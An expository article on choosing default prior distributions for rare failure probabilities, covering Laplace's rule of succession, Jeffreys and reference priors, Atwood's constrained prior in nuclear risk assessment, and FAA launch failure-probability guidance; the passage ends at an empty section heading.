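# Default priors for unknown risks in safety and regulatory decisions

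## Unknown risk parameters and what a prior does to them

A default prior is a probability distribution over an unknown risk that an assessor adopts by rule, before looking at evidence about the particular case. Assessors need one when they must judge how dangerous something is with little or no record of it causing harm, such as a new reactor protection system, an aircraft's flight-control software, or an AI model awaiting release. Statisticians have proposed such priors for two centuries but still disagree about where they should come from, and some hold that nobody should use them.

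The unknown in these cases is the risk parameter, a number that measures how often the system fails or does harm. As Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a rate of failures per hour suits a system that continuously controls something dangerous, while a probability of failure on demand suits one that only acts when something else has gone wrong, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. The required values are often tiny. The figure they found quoted most often, for civil airliners, is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation, and for one processor in urban trains the limit was 10⁻¹² per hour. Limits this strict make sense when many systems run for many years. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years still has about one chance in ten of at least one such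 failure, and the system is only one of many on board.

A regulator may meet such a figure inside a safety case, which Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define as an organised argument, with evidence behind each claim, that a particular system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. Typically the developer writes it, an independent party reviews it, and a regulator or a board of directors decides on the strength of it. In their sketch of a safety case for an AI model, the risk is unacceptable if the model has a probability of 10⁻⁷ or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The evidence in the same sketch consists of capability evaluations, expert consultation and reports from outside testers who attack the model to find its weaknesses. None of that is a probability per year. Somebody has to get from the one to the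 other, and a prior is part of the usual way of doing it. (Safety cases do start from the assumption that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. But this only settles who has to do the arguing. It gives no figure for how likely a failure is.)

### From evidence to a probability

The usual way to update a prior on evidence is Bayes' rule, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrates with a small example in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace 1902, the English translation of a work of 1814). An urn holds two balls, each white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are white, so the urn holds either one ball of each colour or two white balls. The chance of two white draws is 1/4 if the urn is mixed and 1 if both balls are white. These two numbers are the likelihood, the probability of the observed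 evidence under each possible value of the unknown. Laplace gives the two hypotheses equal weight before the draws, and these weights are the prior. Multiplying each weight by its likelihood, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior, which is 1/5 for the mixed urn and 4/5 for the white one. The chance of a white ball on the third draw is then 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1, or 9/10.

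The equal weights did not come from the draws. If someone had filled the urn by tossing a fair coin for the colour of each ball, mixed urns would be twice as common as all-white ones, and the same two draws would make the chance of a third white ball 5/6. Laplace allowed for this, and his principle includes unequal weights for causes that are unequally probable to begin with. He used equal weights when he had no such information, which makes them a default prior, one that applies by convention when nobody has argued for another.

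The calculation also assumes that past trials are representative of future ones. The standard assumption is that the trials are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. This is hard to satisfy in practice. Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs the software will meet in use, and they observe that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from site to site. A software update can also break the assumption, because the updated program is not the one that produced the record. Laplace again gives the extreme case, in which someone changes the coin before every throw, so past throws give no information about the next one.

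### Failures per use and failures per hour

Two models cover most of the field. In the binomial model a system fails with the same unknown probability p at each use, independently of the other uses. If it fails k times in n uses, the likelihood of p is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Assessors commonly pair this with a Beta prior, written Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ for positive a and b. The pairing is convenient because multiplying the two expressions only adds their exponents:

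Beta(a, b), after k failures in n uses, becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

The posterior mean is (a + k)/(a + b + n), so we can read a and b as imaginary failures and successes that the assessor counts before the real ones.

For a system that runs continuously, the Poisson model replaces uses with time. Failures arrive at an unknown rate λ per hour, and if k of them occur in t hours, the likelihood is proportional to λᵏ exp(−λt). The matching prior is the Gamma distribution, Gamma(a, b), with density proportional to λᵃ⁻¹ exp(−bλ):

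Gamma(a, b), after k failures in t hours, becomes Gamma(a + k, b + t).

Its mean is (a + k)/(b + t), so here a is the number of imaginary failures and b is the number of imaginary hours. When failures are rare, the two models give nearly the same answers if uses replace hours.

Setting b to zero in the Gamma prior adds no imaginary hours. Gamma(1, 0), for example, gives the same density to every failure rate from zero to infinity. Its total weight is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution, and statisticians call such a prior improper. They still use improper priors because the posterior is often an ordinary distribution. After t hours without failure, Gamma(1, 0) becomes Gamma(1, t), with mean 1/t. But if a is also zero, the posterior remains improper after a failure-free record of any length.

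### A thousand uses without a failure

A system has gone through 1,000 independent uses without failure, and a regulator wants it to fail at most once in a million uses. The uniform prior spreads its weight evenly over all values of the failure probability p between 0 and 1. It is the Beta(1, 1) distribution, which amounts to one imaginary failure and one imaginary success. With k = 0 failures in n = 1,000 uses, the posterior is Beta(1, 1001). Its mean, 1/1,002, is also the probability that the next use fails, and is about a thousand times the regulator's limit.

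The result is an instance of Laplace's rule of succession. When the probability of an event is unknown, Laplace lets it take any value from zero to one, and he finds that after n occurrences in a row the probability of one more is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This fraction is the average of the unknown probability q when each value of q has weight qⁿ, which is the integral of qⁿ⁺¹ divided by the integral of qⁿ, both taken from 0 to 1. After the thousand uses, the probability of another success is 1,001/1,002. If k of the n trials were failures, the probability that the next trial fails is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Laplace applied the rule to five thousand years of daily sunrises and put the odds on another one at 1,826,214 to 1, but he added that the odds are incomparably greater for somebody who understands what governs the days and seasons. Critics of the rule tend to forget this qualification, which applies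 equally to the thousand uses. A failure probability of 1/1,002 is the answer for an assessor who knows nothing about the system beyond its record, and hardly any real assessor knows so little.

Besides its mean, the posterior can be summarised by a credible upper bound, the value that p lies below with a stated posterior probability. At 95 per cent, the bound here is about 0.003, or three failures in a thousand uses. The posterior probability that the system meets the regulator's limit is about 0.1 per cent, which is a thousand times the prior probability of one in a million but still too low to support a licence. The probability of another 1,000 uses without failure is 1,001/2,001, or about one half.

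More testing would help, but slowly. The posterior mean falls to one in a million only after 999,998 uses without a failure, and the 95 per cent bound falls that low only after about three million.

### Many failures, and none

Enough data will make the prior's effect negligible only if the record contains failures. Suppose two assessors both count one imaginary success, but one counts a whole imaginary failure (a = 1) and the other a tenth of one (a = 0.1). If the system fails 100 times in a long run of uses, their posterior means are nearly in the ratio 101 to 100.1, a difference of less than one per cent that no regulator would care about. If it never fails, the ratio is about ten to one. Further uses without failure lower both means by nearly the same proportion, so the ratio is about the same after a million uses as after a thousand.

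One can see the reason by asking how probable the thousand-use record is for different values of p.

| Failure probability per use | Chance of no failure in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.00004 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.990 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.999 |

The clean record is strong evidence against a failure probability of one in a hundred, but it hardly helps distinguish one in 100,000 from one in a million, since either would produce a clean record almost every time. Between those two values, the posterior has practically the same shape as the prior. The regulator is asking about this range, so the answer depends mostly on the choice of prior.

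Safety regulators usually have to work with records that show no failures, mainly because the target failure rates are so low. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back over twenty years of the problem and found that requirements had grown stricter without matching progress in ways to verify them. The protection system of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, had needed a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁷; for the proposed UK EPR, a later reactor design, the figure was 10⁻⁹. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is one failure in about 114,000 years of running. Both a system that met such a target and one a hundred times worse would almost certainly show no failures in any single test of practical length.

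Some records contain many failures, but they mostly come from software of modest reliability. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini reported the test history of a command and control system in which engineers repaired each fault as it appeared. By the 40th failure, the estimated mean time to the next one was 289 units of running time, and by the 130th it had risen to 1,054. That improvement of less than fourfold required nearly twelve times as much total testing. Engineers find the most frequent faults first, so each later repair removes a smaller part of the risk.

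Repair also makes a system's earlier record less reliable as evidence, because a bad fix can introduce a new fault. For safety-critical software, the two authors saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix. So even a system with a history of failures reaches the regulator with a failure-free run since its last repair, and that run may be short.

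Industrial standards such as IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, allow evidence of this kind. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, an annex to IEC 61508 describes how to qualify existing software by counting demands or operating hours without failure. The annex is informative, so following it is optional, and the standard includes a warning that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate with such techniques.

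### Four views of the default

If the conclusion drawn from a clean record depends so heavily on the prior, someone has to decide where the prior comes from. On one view, a formal rule can derive it from the mathematics of the model alone; the best-known example is the Jeffreys prior. Others would base the default on the track record of similar systems, their reference class, and on the judgement of experts who know them. A third group rejects any single prior and uses either none or a whole set. They can point to what Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, call the "difficult problem of expressing prior beliefs" about a failure probability. Finally, one can treat a default prior as a regulatory rule, like a speed limit, which an authority chooses for the effects of everyone following it and which need not represent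 anyone's beliefs.

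## The view that a formal rule can supply the default

If assessors could choose their own priors, two might study the same clean record and report failure probabilities that differ tenfold, and a developer could hire the one who gave the lower figure. A public rule that fixes the prior before anybody sees the record would prevent this, and outsiders could check the result without asking what the assessor privately believed. In *Constrained Noninformative Priors*, a report to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Atwood (1994) expected people with various agendas to challenge any risk assessment. He thought a noninformative prior, which expresses ignorance and leaves the result to the data as far as possible, was ideal for defensibility.

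Another argument for the rule is philosophical. If a probability measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim, then two people with the same evidence should assign the same probability, whatever their temperaments. Laplace and the physicists Harold Jeffreys and Edwin Jaynes reasoned broadly in this way, and the statisticians José Bernardo and James Berger have looked for rules that would serve the same purpose. In 1931 Jeffreys wrote that anyone who assigns a different probability on the same data "is simply wrong". He later gave up this view, as Kass and Wasserman (1996) show in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*. By 1955 he allowed that there might be many equally good ways to express ignorance, and he suggested choosing one by international agreement, as scientists do with units of measurement. This weaker position is easier to defend because it does not assume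 that ignorance has a single correct representation.

The main rival to this view among Bayesians is subjectivism, which holds that a prior is a person's actual degree of belief and needs no special justification. Kass and Wasserman found that subjectivism had become the dominant philosophy, yet most Bayesian analyses used priors from a formal rule. Methods for drawing out personal beliefs had to be built from scratch for each problem, and few statisticians used them.

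### Equal weights

The oldest rule is the principle of indifference, which Laplace applied to his urn. It gives every possibility the same probability unless there is a definite reason to favour one. Jeffreys defended it on the grounds that unequal weights express more confidence in one hypothesis than another, which an assessor without data or reasons should not do. The rule can also be defended by symmetry. If nothing in the assessor's information distinguishes the possibilities, swapping their labels should not change the weights, and only equal weights stay the same under every swap.

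The philosopher Richard Pettigrew instead argues for indifference on grounds of accuracy. One common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the probability assigned to each possibility and its truth value, which is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. With two possibilities, equal probabilities score 0.5 whichever is true. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.02 if the favoured possibility is true but 1.62 if it is false. In general, equal probabilities over n possibilities always score 1 − 1/n, and any other assignment does worse in at least one case. So a person without evidence who wants to limit the worst possible inaccuracy should assign equal probabilities. The argument assumes a fixed, finite list of possibilities, a measure that treats them all alike, and the aim of guarding against the worst case. Safety regulators may sympathise with that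 aim, but the most inaccurate belief is not necessarily the one that leads to the most deaths.

The need for a fixed list of possibilities causes the most trouble, because the probabilities depend on how the list is divided. Kass and Wasserman repeat the statistician Glenn Shafer's example of whether there is life in orbit around the star Sirius. If the possibilities are life and no life, indifference gives life a probability of 1/2. If they are life, planets without life, and no planets, it gives 1/3. Kass and Wasserman do not think this problem is very serious in practice, since scientific judgement usually suggests a sensible level of detail. That may be so, but the rule then depends on judgement.

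The same difficulty arises with a continuous risk parameter and underlies the wine-and-water paradox. A prior that is flat in the failure probability p gives a one-in-a-million chance that p is below 10⁻⁶, while a prior that is flat in the logarithm of p, between 10⁻⁹ and 1, gives a one-in-three chance. Assessors using either prior could claim to be indifferent. Jeffreys wanted a rule that would give the same answer whether the assessor worked with p or its logarithm.

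### The Jeffreys prior

Jeffreys's general rule, published in 1946, makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. The Fisher information measures how sharply the data should distinguish a parameter value from nearby values, and it equals minus the expected second derivative of the log-likelihood.

For a single use of a system that fails with probability p, let x be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The log-likelihood is x log p + (1 − x) log(1 − p), and its second derivative is −x/p² − (1 − x)/(1 − p)². The average value of x is p, so the Fisher information is

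I(p) = p/p² + (1 − p)/(1 − p)² = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)).

The Jeffreys prior is therefore proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. A plan to observe n uses multiplies the information by n, and this constant drops out when the prior is rescaled. (Other test plans do change the prior, because the expectation runs over records that the test could have produced, and this dependence on the stopping rule is a standing objection.)

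For a Poisson count of k failures in t hours at rate λ, the log-likelihood is k log λ − λt, apart from a constant, and its second derivative is −k/λ². The expected number of failures is λt, so the information is t/λ. The prior is proportional to the square root of the information, and therefore to 1/√λ. This is Gamma(1/2, 0), an improper prior.

Atwood interprets the Jeffreys prior for binomial data as half a failure in one trial, and the Jeffreys prior for Poisson data as half a failure in no time. After the 1,000 failure-free uses in the earlier example, the binomial version gives a posterior mean of 1/2,002, about half of what the uniform prior gave. It also gives very safe systems much more prior probability. The prior probability of meeting the regulator's limit of one in a million is about one in 1,600, compared with one in a million under the uniform prior.

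The attraction of the rule is that a change of units or of parameter makes no difference. Let φ be any smooth one-to-one function of a parameter θ. By the chain rule, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to φ is its slope with respect to θ multiplied by dθ/dφ. Fisher information is also the expected square of this slope, so

I(φ) = I(θ) × (dθ/dφ)², and hence √I(φ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|.

The factor |dθ/dφ| converts a probability density for θ into a density for φ, so applying the rule directly to φ gives the same prior as applying it to θ and converting the result.

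Suppose one engineer works with the failure rate λ and another with the mean time between failures, T = 1/λ. To convert the prior 1/√λ, the first engineer writes it as √T and multiplies by |dλ/dT|, which is 1/T², so the density for T is proportional to T to the power −3/2. If the second engineer applies the rule directly to T, the information is t/λ × 1/T⁴, or t/T³, and its square root gives the same density. Flat priors lack this consistency, because a prior that is flat in λ becomes proportional to 1/T² when converted, whereas the second engineer would have started with a prior that is flat in T.

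The Jeffreys prior is also a flat prior on a scale chosen to make the data equally precise everywhere. For a failure rate λ, that scale is √λ, because when failures are numerous, an estimate of √λ has a variance of about 1/(4t) whatever the true rate is. A flat density for √λ is equivalent to a density for λ proportional to 1/√λ. For the binomial model, the corresponding scale is the arcsine of √p. Jeffreys's rule therefore uses the experiment to determine which quantity gets a flat prior, giving equal weight to ranges that the data can distinguish equally well. It assumes that the statistical model is right and that the design of the experiment is a reasonable guide to ignorance about the system, and a critic can dispute either assumption.

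### Information and reference priors

In 1979 Bernardo proposed measuring how little information a prior contains by how much an experiment would add. The gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, that is, the average of log(posterior/prior) under the posterior. Before the experiment, one can compute only the expected gain. Bernardo's reference prior maximizes this expected gain as the number of observations grows without limit.

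For one parameter and a large number n of independent observations, Kass and Wasserman give the expected gain from a prior with density w(θ) as approximately

½ log(n/2πe) + ∫ w(θ) log(√I(θ)/w(θ)) dθ.

The first term does not involve the prior. The second is largest when w(θ) is proportional to √I(θ), so Bernardo's criterion leads back to the Jeffreys prior. (For a failure rate with no upper limit one must first restrict the range, because the total weight of 1/√λ is infinite.)

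The two approaches differ when a model has several parameters and the assessor cares about only one. In one example, each component in a batch is measured twice, and the components have different true values but the instrument's error variance is the same for all. Jeffreys's rule, applied to all the parameters at once, gives an estimate of the variance that approaches half the true value as components are added. Jeffreys had noticed this kind of problem and treated such parameters separately. Berger and Bernardo built a general procedure that first finds a reference prior for the unwanted parameters with the parameter of interest held fixed, averages them out, and then finds a reference prior for the parameter of interest. In this example, its estimate converges to the true variance. Berger, Bernardo and Sun credit the stepwise method with avoiding other known problems, such as marginalisation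 paradoxes. A drawback is that ranking the parameters differently by importance generally gives a different prior, so two assessors with the same information must also agree on the ranking to get the same prior.

The same mathematics describes a game in which an adversary picks a value of θ and a forecaster who does not know it assigns probabilities to all the possible records. The forecaster's loss is the divergence of these probabilities from the true ones. If the adversary draws θ from a distribution known to the forecaster, the best forecast averages the model over that distribution, and the expected loss equals the expected information gain. The prior with the largest gain is therefore the hardest to forecast against, or "least favourable". According to Clarke and Ghosal, Ibragimov and Hasminsky established in 1973 that the Jeffreys prior has this property in the limit of many observations,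 and Clarke and Barron gave the modern formulation in 1994. Using this prior keeps the forecaster's worst-case loss close to the smallest achievable. *The Optimality of Jeffreys Prior for Online Density Estimation* (2012) adds a converse that applies when forecasters predict one observation at a time under logarithmic loss, where a Bayesian strategy is optimal only if it uses the Jeffreys prior.

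Like Pettigrew's argument, this strong result rests on minimising the worst case. But it assumes a smooth and correct model, parameter values away from the edges of their range, a loss that measures only information, and many observations. With few observations, the information-maximising prior is very different. For one use of a system, it puts half its weight on p = 0 and half on p = 1, because one observation then determines p, but no engineer would adopt such a prior. Abbott and Machta (2017) study the equivalent problem in communication engineering, where the best distribution of inputs typically consists of a limited number of separate values and becomes continuous only as the noise goes to zero, for example when the same message is repeated many times.

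A thousand uses is not a large number of observations for a system that fails once in a million uses. The expected number of failures in the record is 0.001, while the approximations behind these theorems require many failures. *Nonsubjective priors via predictive relative entropy regret* compares Beta(1/2, 1/2) with an alternative that seems to perform better in the limit, and finds that the alternative predicts poorly in finite samples when the probability is close to 0 or 1. This offers some reassurance about Beta(1/2, 1/2), but it only shows that one alternative is worse.

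The Jeffreys prior can also be defended on frequentist grounds, which judge a method by how often it would be right in repeated use. In 1963 Welch and Peers examined credible bounds for a single parameter. If an assessor repeatedly computes a 95 per cent bound on new data, it should lie on the correct side of the true value about 95 per cent of the time. For priors in general, the error in this percentage shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, but with the Jeffreys prior it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. An assessor who distrusts all priors could therefore accept the Jeffreys bound, at least for large samples from a regular model.

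The match is much less close for records without failures. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound from the Jeffreys prior is about 0.0019. If the true failure probability is 0.002, such a record has a probability of 13.5 per cent, and the bound then falls below the true value. With one or more failures the bound is above the true value, so the actual coverage is 86.5 per cent. Kass and Wasserman, who are sympathetic to formal rules, conclude that Jeffreys's rules are reasonable with large samples, but that it is dangerous to put faith in any default when the sample is small relative to the number of parameters. If the failure rates at issue are low enough, even a long record without failures counts as a small sample.

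### Maximum entropy

Jaynes's method suits an assessor who knows something about the parameter, but too little to specify a whole distribution. The assessor chooses the distribution with the largest entropy among those consistent with what is known. For a finite list of possibilities with weights wᵢ, entropy is −Σ wᵢ log wᵢ, a measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon derived from three axioms. Without further information, entropy is largest when all weights are equal, so the principle of indifference is a special case of the method. If the assessor also knows the average of some quantity X, each possibility gets a weight proportional to exp(cXᵢ), with the constant c chosen to match that average. The method's advocates argue that any other distribution would add information that the assessor does not have.

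Maximum entropy can conflict with Bayes' rule. Kass and Wasserman give an example from Teddy Seidenfeld. If all we know about a die is that its average roll is 3.5, maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6. We then learn that the roll was odd. Bayes' rule gives 1/3 each to the faces 1, 3 and 5, but maximising entropy again, with the average still held at 3.5, gives them 0.22, 0.32 and 0.47. An assessor can avoid this by using maximum entropy only to set the prior and Bayes' rule for every update after that.

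Continuous parameters pose a further problem because entropy has to be measured relative to a base distribution that represents complete ignorance. Kass and Wasserman remark that choosing this base is almost as hard as choosing a prior. Atwood used the Jeffreys prior as the base.

### A constrained prior for nuclear plants

The plain Jeffreys prior gave Atwood unrealistic results. Nuclear risk assessors divide a safety system into parts, estimate a failure probability for each, and combine the estimates. The prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), has a mean of 1/2, so before any data, each part is expected to fail half the time. Atwood calls this "ridiculous" for reactor safety equipment, and with sparse data the posterior stays too close to that value.

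Atwood's example is the high-pressure coolant injection system, a standby system that pumps water into a boiling-water reactor when the water level is low. The data covered 1987 to 1993 and six ways in which the system could fail or fail to recover. With all seven years pooled, the Jeffreys prior gave a mean failure probability of 0.058 per demand. But the customer wanted to see whether reliability had changed over time, and when Atwood analysed each year separately with the same prior, every year had a higher mean than the pooled estimate. The mean was highest for 1993, largely because that year had only two unplanned demands. For a failure mode with no failures in two demands, the Jeffreys prior gives a posterior mean of 1/6.

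He therefore looked for a prior with a realistic mean that was otherwise as uninformative as possible. Let φ again be the scale on which the Jeffreys prior is flat, and g the prior density on that scale. The task is to maximise the entropy −∫ g log g dφ, subject to g having a total weight of 1 and the parameter θ having a chosen mean θ₀. Introducing a multiplier for each condition and setting the derivative to zero shows that log g must have the form a + cθ, so g is proportional to exp(cθ). Converting back to θ brings in the factor √I(θ), and the constrained noninformative prior is

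w(θ) ∝ exp(cθ) √I(θ).

For a failure rate this is λ to the power −1/2 multiplied by exp(cλ), which is a Gamma distribution with a = 1/2 and b = −c. Its mean is 1/(2b), so a prior mean of λ₀ requires b = 1/(2λ₀). The prior and posterior are therefore

Gamma(1/2, 1/(2λ₀)), which after k failures in t hours becomes Gamma(k + 1/2, t + 1/(2λ₀)).

Suppose engineers expect about one failure per 1,000 hours, and the system then runs for 1,000 hours without failing. With λ₀ = 0.001, the prior amounts to half a failure in 500 hours. The posterior is Gamma(1/2, 1500), with mean 0.5/1,500, or about 0.00033 per hour. The plain Jeffreys prior gives a mean of 0.5/1,000, or 0.0005 per hour.

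| Prior | Imaginary evidence | Posterior mean per hour | 95 per cent upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Gamma(1, 0) | One failure in no time | 0.001 | 0.0030 |
| Jeffreys, Gamma(1/2, 0) | Half a failure in no time | 0.0005 | 0.0019 |
| Constrained, Gamma(1/2, 500) | Half a failure in 500 hours | 0.00033 | 0.0013 |

The binomial version has no equally simple form, so Atwood tabulated Beta distributions that approximate it. When he applied them to the coolant system, the yearly means became comparable to the pooled figure, and 1993 went from the worst year to one of the better ones. But he took the prior means from the pooled record, so each year's data counted twice, once in the prior mean and once in the update. He noted that when the mean is an estimate, the prior should also reflect its uncertainty.

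The method became part of nuclear practice. The *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003), written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covers both the Jeffreys prior and the constrained version. Idaho National Laboratory's page *Other Documents*, last updated in May 2024, still lists the handbook as a source for the methods behind the laboratory's studies of operating experience.

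By 2010 the constrained prior was the most common of the priors that fix a mean and little else, according to *Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA* (Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros, 2010). (PSA stands for probabilistic safety assessment.) The paper also shows that this prior can resist data far more than its name suggests. Its example is a pump with a prior mean of 0.001 failures per demand and a test of 50 demands. If the pump failed 25 times, the Jeffreys prior would put its failure probability near 0.5, but the constrained prior would put it at only about 0.05. The constrained prior has a light tail, with only one part in a thousand of its weight above about 0.01, so even terrible data cannot raise the estimate very far. For a regulator, underestimating the failure probability is the dangerous error. Kelly and colleagues found that priors with heavier tails moved toward the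 data much sooner.

They also point out that the choice of entropy definition is arbitrary. Before Atwood, nuclear analysts mostly used a definition that takes a flat distribution as the base. Under that definition, the prior for a failure rate with mean 0.001 is the exponential distribution Gamma(1, 1000), and the posterior mean after 1,000 hours without a failure is 0.0005. Two assessors who know the same mean and maximise entropy can therefore report different estimates, 0.00033 and 0.0005.

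The guessed mean usually matters more than the definition of entropy. If the engineers in the worked example had expected one failure in 10,000 hours instead of one in 1,000, the same clean record would have given a posterior mean of about 0.00008 per hour, a quarter of the earlier figure. The formula does not supply this expectation, so they would have to get it from experience with similar equipment or from people who know the system.

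## The view that the default should come from track records and expert judgement

Atwood's constrained prior needs a mean failure rate from outside the formula. Subjective and empirical Bayesians would take the whole prior from outside sources. Before anyone uses a new system, an assessor usually knows what kind of system it is, who built it, and how earlier systems of that kind performed. A prior chosen to represent ignorance leaves out this evidence, and the omission matters most when the system has little record of its own.

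Space launches show how much accuracy a formal prior can lose by ignoring track records. Before a rocket's first flight, the Jeffreys prior gives an expected failure probability of 1/2, whoever built the rocket. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses commercial launches, examined the worldwide record from 1980 to 2002. Its *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) reports that operators that had never launched successfully failed in 8 of 11 attempts, while experienced developers failed in 5 of 18. The prior is too optimistic about newcomers and too pessimistic about experienced developers, and an assessor could correct both errors by checking the builder's track record.

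Subjective Bayesians can put anything they know into the prior, such as an engineer's unease about a particular valve. Empirical Bayesians, following the statistician Herbert Robbins's work in the 1950s, estimate the prior from the results of similar cases. Their prior describes a real population, so new data can show that it is wrong.

In the best-known demonstration, from 1975, Bradley Efron and Carl Morris took the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 times at bat and tried to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. Moving every player's figure towards the group average cut the total squared error by more than two thirds, but it made the predictions worse for some exceptional players. This is a concern for regulators because the same procedure makes an exceptionally dangerous system look less dangerous than it is.

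### From a fixed number to similar launches

A launch risk analysis multiplies the probability of vehicle failure by the harm a failure would do. Current US rules, in the eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, limit the result for the general public to 10⁻⁴ expected casualties per launch. The regulator will therefore tolerate less harm per failure when the failure probability is higher.

In October 2000 the FAA proposed to set this probability by rule. Every vehicle would get 0.31 for its first 15 flights and 0.10 for the next 15, and the operator would use the vehicle's own record only from 30 flights on. A rocket with ten successes in ten flights would have kept the same 0.31 as one with ten failures. The 2005 guide called the proposal rigid and replaced it with a method that starts from the flights of vehicles "developed and launched in similar circumstances". Similarity could depend on the design,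 the development process, the team's experience, the operator's earlier vehicles and the country. There were too few launches to sort by all five, but a working group of the FAA and the US Air Force found that the developer's launch experience made a great difference. The group counted developers as experienced if they had produced at least one vehicle with a demonstrated failure probability of 33 per cent or less.

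For a vehicle with fewer than two flights, the guide's baseline is the upper limit of a 60 per cent two-sided confidence interval for the similar launches. This leaves 20 per cent in each tail. After k failures in n launches, the upper limit is the value of p for which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 20 per cent:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.20, summed over i from 0 to k.

Solving this for 8 failures in 11 launches gives a baseline of 0.86, and for 5 in 18 it gives 0.40. The raw frequencies are 0.73 and 0.28, so the method adds a margin for the small samples. If we treat the risk as one failure probability times one average consequence, the limit on expected casualties per failure is 0.00012 for a newcomer and 0.00025 for an experienced developer. The old figure of 0.31 would have allowed both 0.00032, which was most lenient, relative to the real risk, for the operators most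 likely to fail.

After two flights, the guide uses only the vehicle's own record, not those of similar vehicles. The guide's reference value is normally the midpoint of the 60 per cent interval, which is 0.28 for two failures in eight flights and 0.09 for none in eight. The FAA also accepted a Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior, which gives 0.30 and 0.10 for the same records.

The switch causes an oddly large drop in the estimate, from 0.86 to 0.28 for a newcomer whose first two flights succeed. Part of the drop comes from replacing an upper limit with a midpoint, but most of it comes from discarding the 11 earlier launches. If the assessor kept those launches, gave them the same weight as the vehicle's own flights, and started from a uniform prior, the estimate after two successes would be 9/15, or 0.60. An empirical Bayesian would treat two successful flights as some evidence that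 a newcomer is better than its peers, but not nearly enough to disregard the peers' record.

### The draft circular of 2025

The FAA has come to a similar view. As of August 2026, its regulation still requires operators to account for similar vehicles when a vehicle has flown fewer than twice, and for the vehicle's own flights "in a statistically valid manner" after that. But the FAA's draft advisory circular *Probability of Failure Analysis* advises operators to keep using similar vehicles' flights after the vehicle's second flight and to combine them with its own record, commonly by Bayesian updating. Operators may drop the similar vehicles' flights once the vehicle's record is long enough to show that it is different. Under the draft, the binomial table from the earlier rules is no longer the preferred method, because it leaves out prior information about the vehicle and its operator.

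Its criteria for similarity fall under three headings. Vehicle characteristics include the propellants, the control system, the maturity of the technology and the vehicle's history. The reliability approach covers how rigorously the developer tests and analyses the design before flight. Companies that expect to learn from early crashes have tended to have more early crashes. Organisational processes include the safety programme, staff turnover and the developer's experience. An operator can choose a different comparison for each phase of flight. For example, a winged vehicle returning from orbit might resemble a capsule while under high load but not while gliding.

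After choosing criteria, the operator should check that they separate vehicles that really differ. For each group with r failures and s successes, the operator uses the Jeffreys prior to calculate the distribution Beta(r + 0.5, s + 0.5), then looks at how far the distributions overlap. The circular's example uses the first two flights of new vehicles by new operators, of which 19 out of 67 failed. It divides them by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was brand new. One group had 10 failures in 14 flights, and the other two had 4 in 27 and 5 in 26. The first group's distribution hardly overlaps the others, so that group can be treated separately. The probability that the group with 5 failures is really worse than the group with 4 is only about two in three, so the circular treats the distinction between them as meaningless.

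This is a sensible use of a formal prior, since 14 or 27 flights with several failures are enough to outweigh it. However, the comparison does not account for how many splits an analyst tried before finding one that worked. The circular partly guards against this by requiring a logical reason for each criterion, so an analyst may not separate out every fourth flight just because those flights went badly. It also tells operators to set a numerical threshold for significance but does not supply one.

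The draft also leans towards caution. Bayesian updating usually puts the estimate between the group's failure rate and the vehicle's own, so a vehicle that has failed more often than its group gets a lower estimate than its own record would give. Under the circular, the prediction should not normally fall below the vehicle's own failure frequency, which removes most of this reduction.

The FAA does not appear to have finalised the circular. It invited comments until 24 September 2025 in its notice *Advisory Circular No. 450.131-1, Probability of Failure* (2025). By 1 October the circular was not on the agency's list of drafts open for comment, *Commercial Space Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs)*, and in April 2026 it was still not on the list of issued guidance, *Commercial Space Advisory Circulars (ACs)*. The agency has begun to revise the launch rules. None of the five proposals described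 in The Vanguard USA's *FAA proposes five rules to ease Part 450 launch licensing* (2026) would change how operators estimate failure probability, although one would shorten the description of methods they must submit. A larger overhaul is due in 2027, according to *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley.

### Engineering models and early flights

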